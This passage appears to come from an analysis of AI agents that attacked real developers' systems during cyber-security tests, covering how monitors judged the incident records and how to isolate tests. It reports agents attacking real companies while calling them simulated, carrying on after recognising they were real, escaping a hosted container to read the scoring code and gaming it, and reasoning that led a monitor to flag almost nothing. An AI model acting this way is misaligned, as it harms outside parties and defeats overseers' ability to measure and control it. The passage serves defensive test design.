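This reasoning assumes that a model attacks because it believes the target is fake. The experiments with edited evidence suggest that this is roughly true of the internal research model, which always stopped when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the target was real. It looks much less true of Mythos 5, whose actions stayed the same even when the evidence changed its statements. If a model calls its target fake because it already intends to attack, a more convincing simulation would change what the model says but leave the attack rate about the same, so there would be little reason to discount the rate measured in simulation.

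I think AISI makes the stronger case for deciding whether a model has a problem, and Anthropic's caution is right for predicting how often the problem will appear. Editing the evidence, as both groups did, is the best available way to find out how much to discount a particular model's results. This is slow and requires access to the model's full reasoning, which most outside researchers don't have.

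### What monitors made of the incident records

Anthropic also ran its monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The results are some of the only evidence on how monitors respond to serious misbehaviour on real systems. One monitor, which checks records after the fact for sabotage and reckless behaviour, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

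Hiding the reasoning from the monitor does not work in every case. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing, and it flagged nothing when it was given the actions alone. An experimenter could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate any record that either run flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

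A different monitor, which approves or blocks each action before it happens, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's during their attacks, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks the last figure may be low because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the monitor was instructed to allow. Anthropic's newest blocking monitors reliably caught all three incidents, but they were built after the incidents, so their designers already knew about the test cases.

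A replica experiment would miss the failure with Mythos 5 unless the experimenter counted each acceptance of the agent's excuse as a missed warning.

### Isolation that does not depend on the agent

The agents in these tests mistook real systems for simulated ones, recognised that they were real and carried on, or stopped in one run but continued in most repeats. An experimenter therefore cannot rely on an agent to recognise where a test ends and stay inside it, so the network has to block connections outside the test whatever the agent believes.

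AISI now plans to require a specific justification for internet access and to control that access more finely. It is also adding monitors that watch tests as they run. In July, its general security monitoring flagged the behaviour three days after it began, and the team then stopped everything within about an hour. AISI has since searched old records for similar behaviour, about 40,000 of them according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

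Agents can also escape a container that was meant to be sealed, and this can invalidate a measurement even when it harms nobody outside. During the Hugging Face reproduction, some agents found a weakness in the commercial service that hosted the test environment and downloaded the test's source code. They read how the scoring worked and changed their behaviour to suit it, so the researchers had to exclude those runs.

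Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company's name nearly matched that of the fictional target. Replica websites carry a similar risk. WebHarbor's replicas use the real names of the sites they copy, so an agent that can also reach the internet may log in, post or buy on the original. Displaying a realistic address while redirecting requests to the replica is also risky, because the agent reaches the real site if the redirect fails. It's safer to block every address except those of the replica's own servers.

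The prompt should also be accurate. Anthropic's prompts said there was no internet access, which gave the agents a reason to explain away whatever they found. An agent with an impossible task needs a way to give up. When Anthropic added a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the internal research model used it every time within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the harness kept it running.
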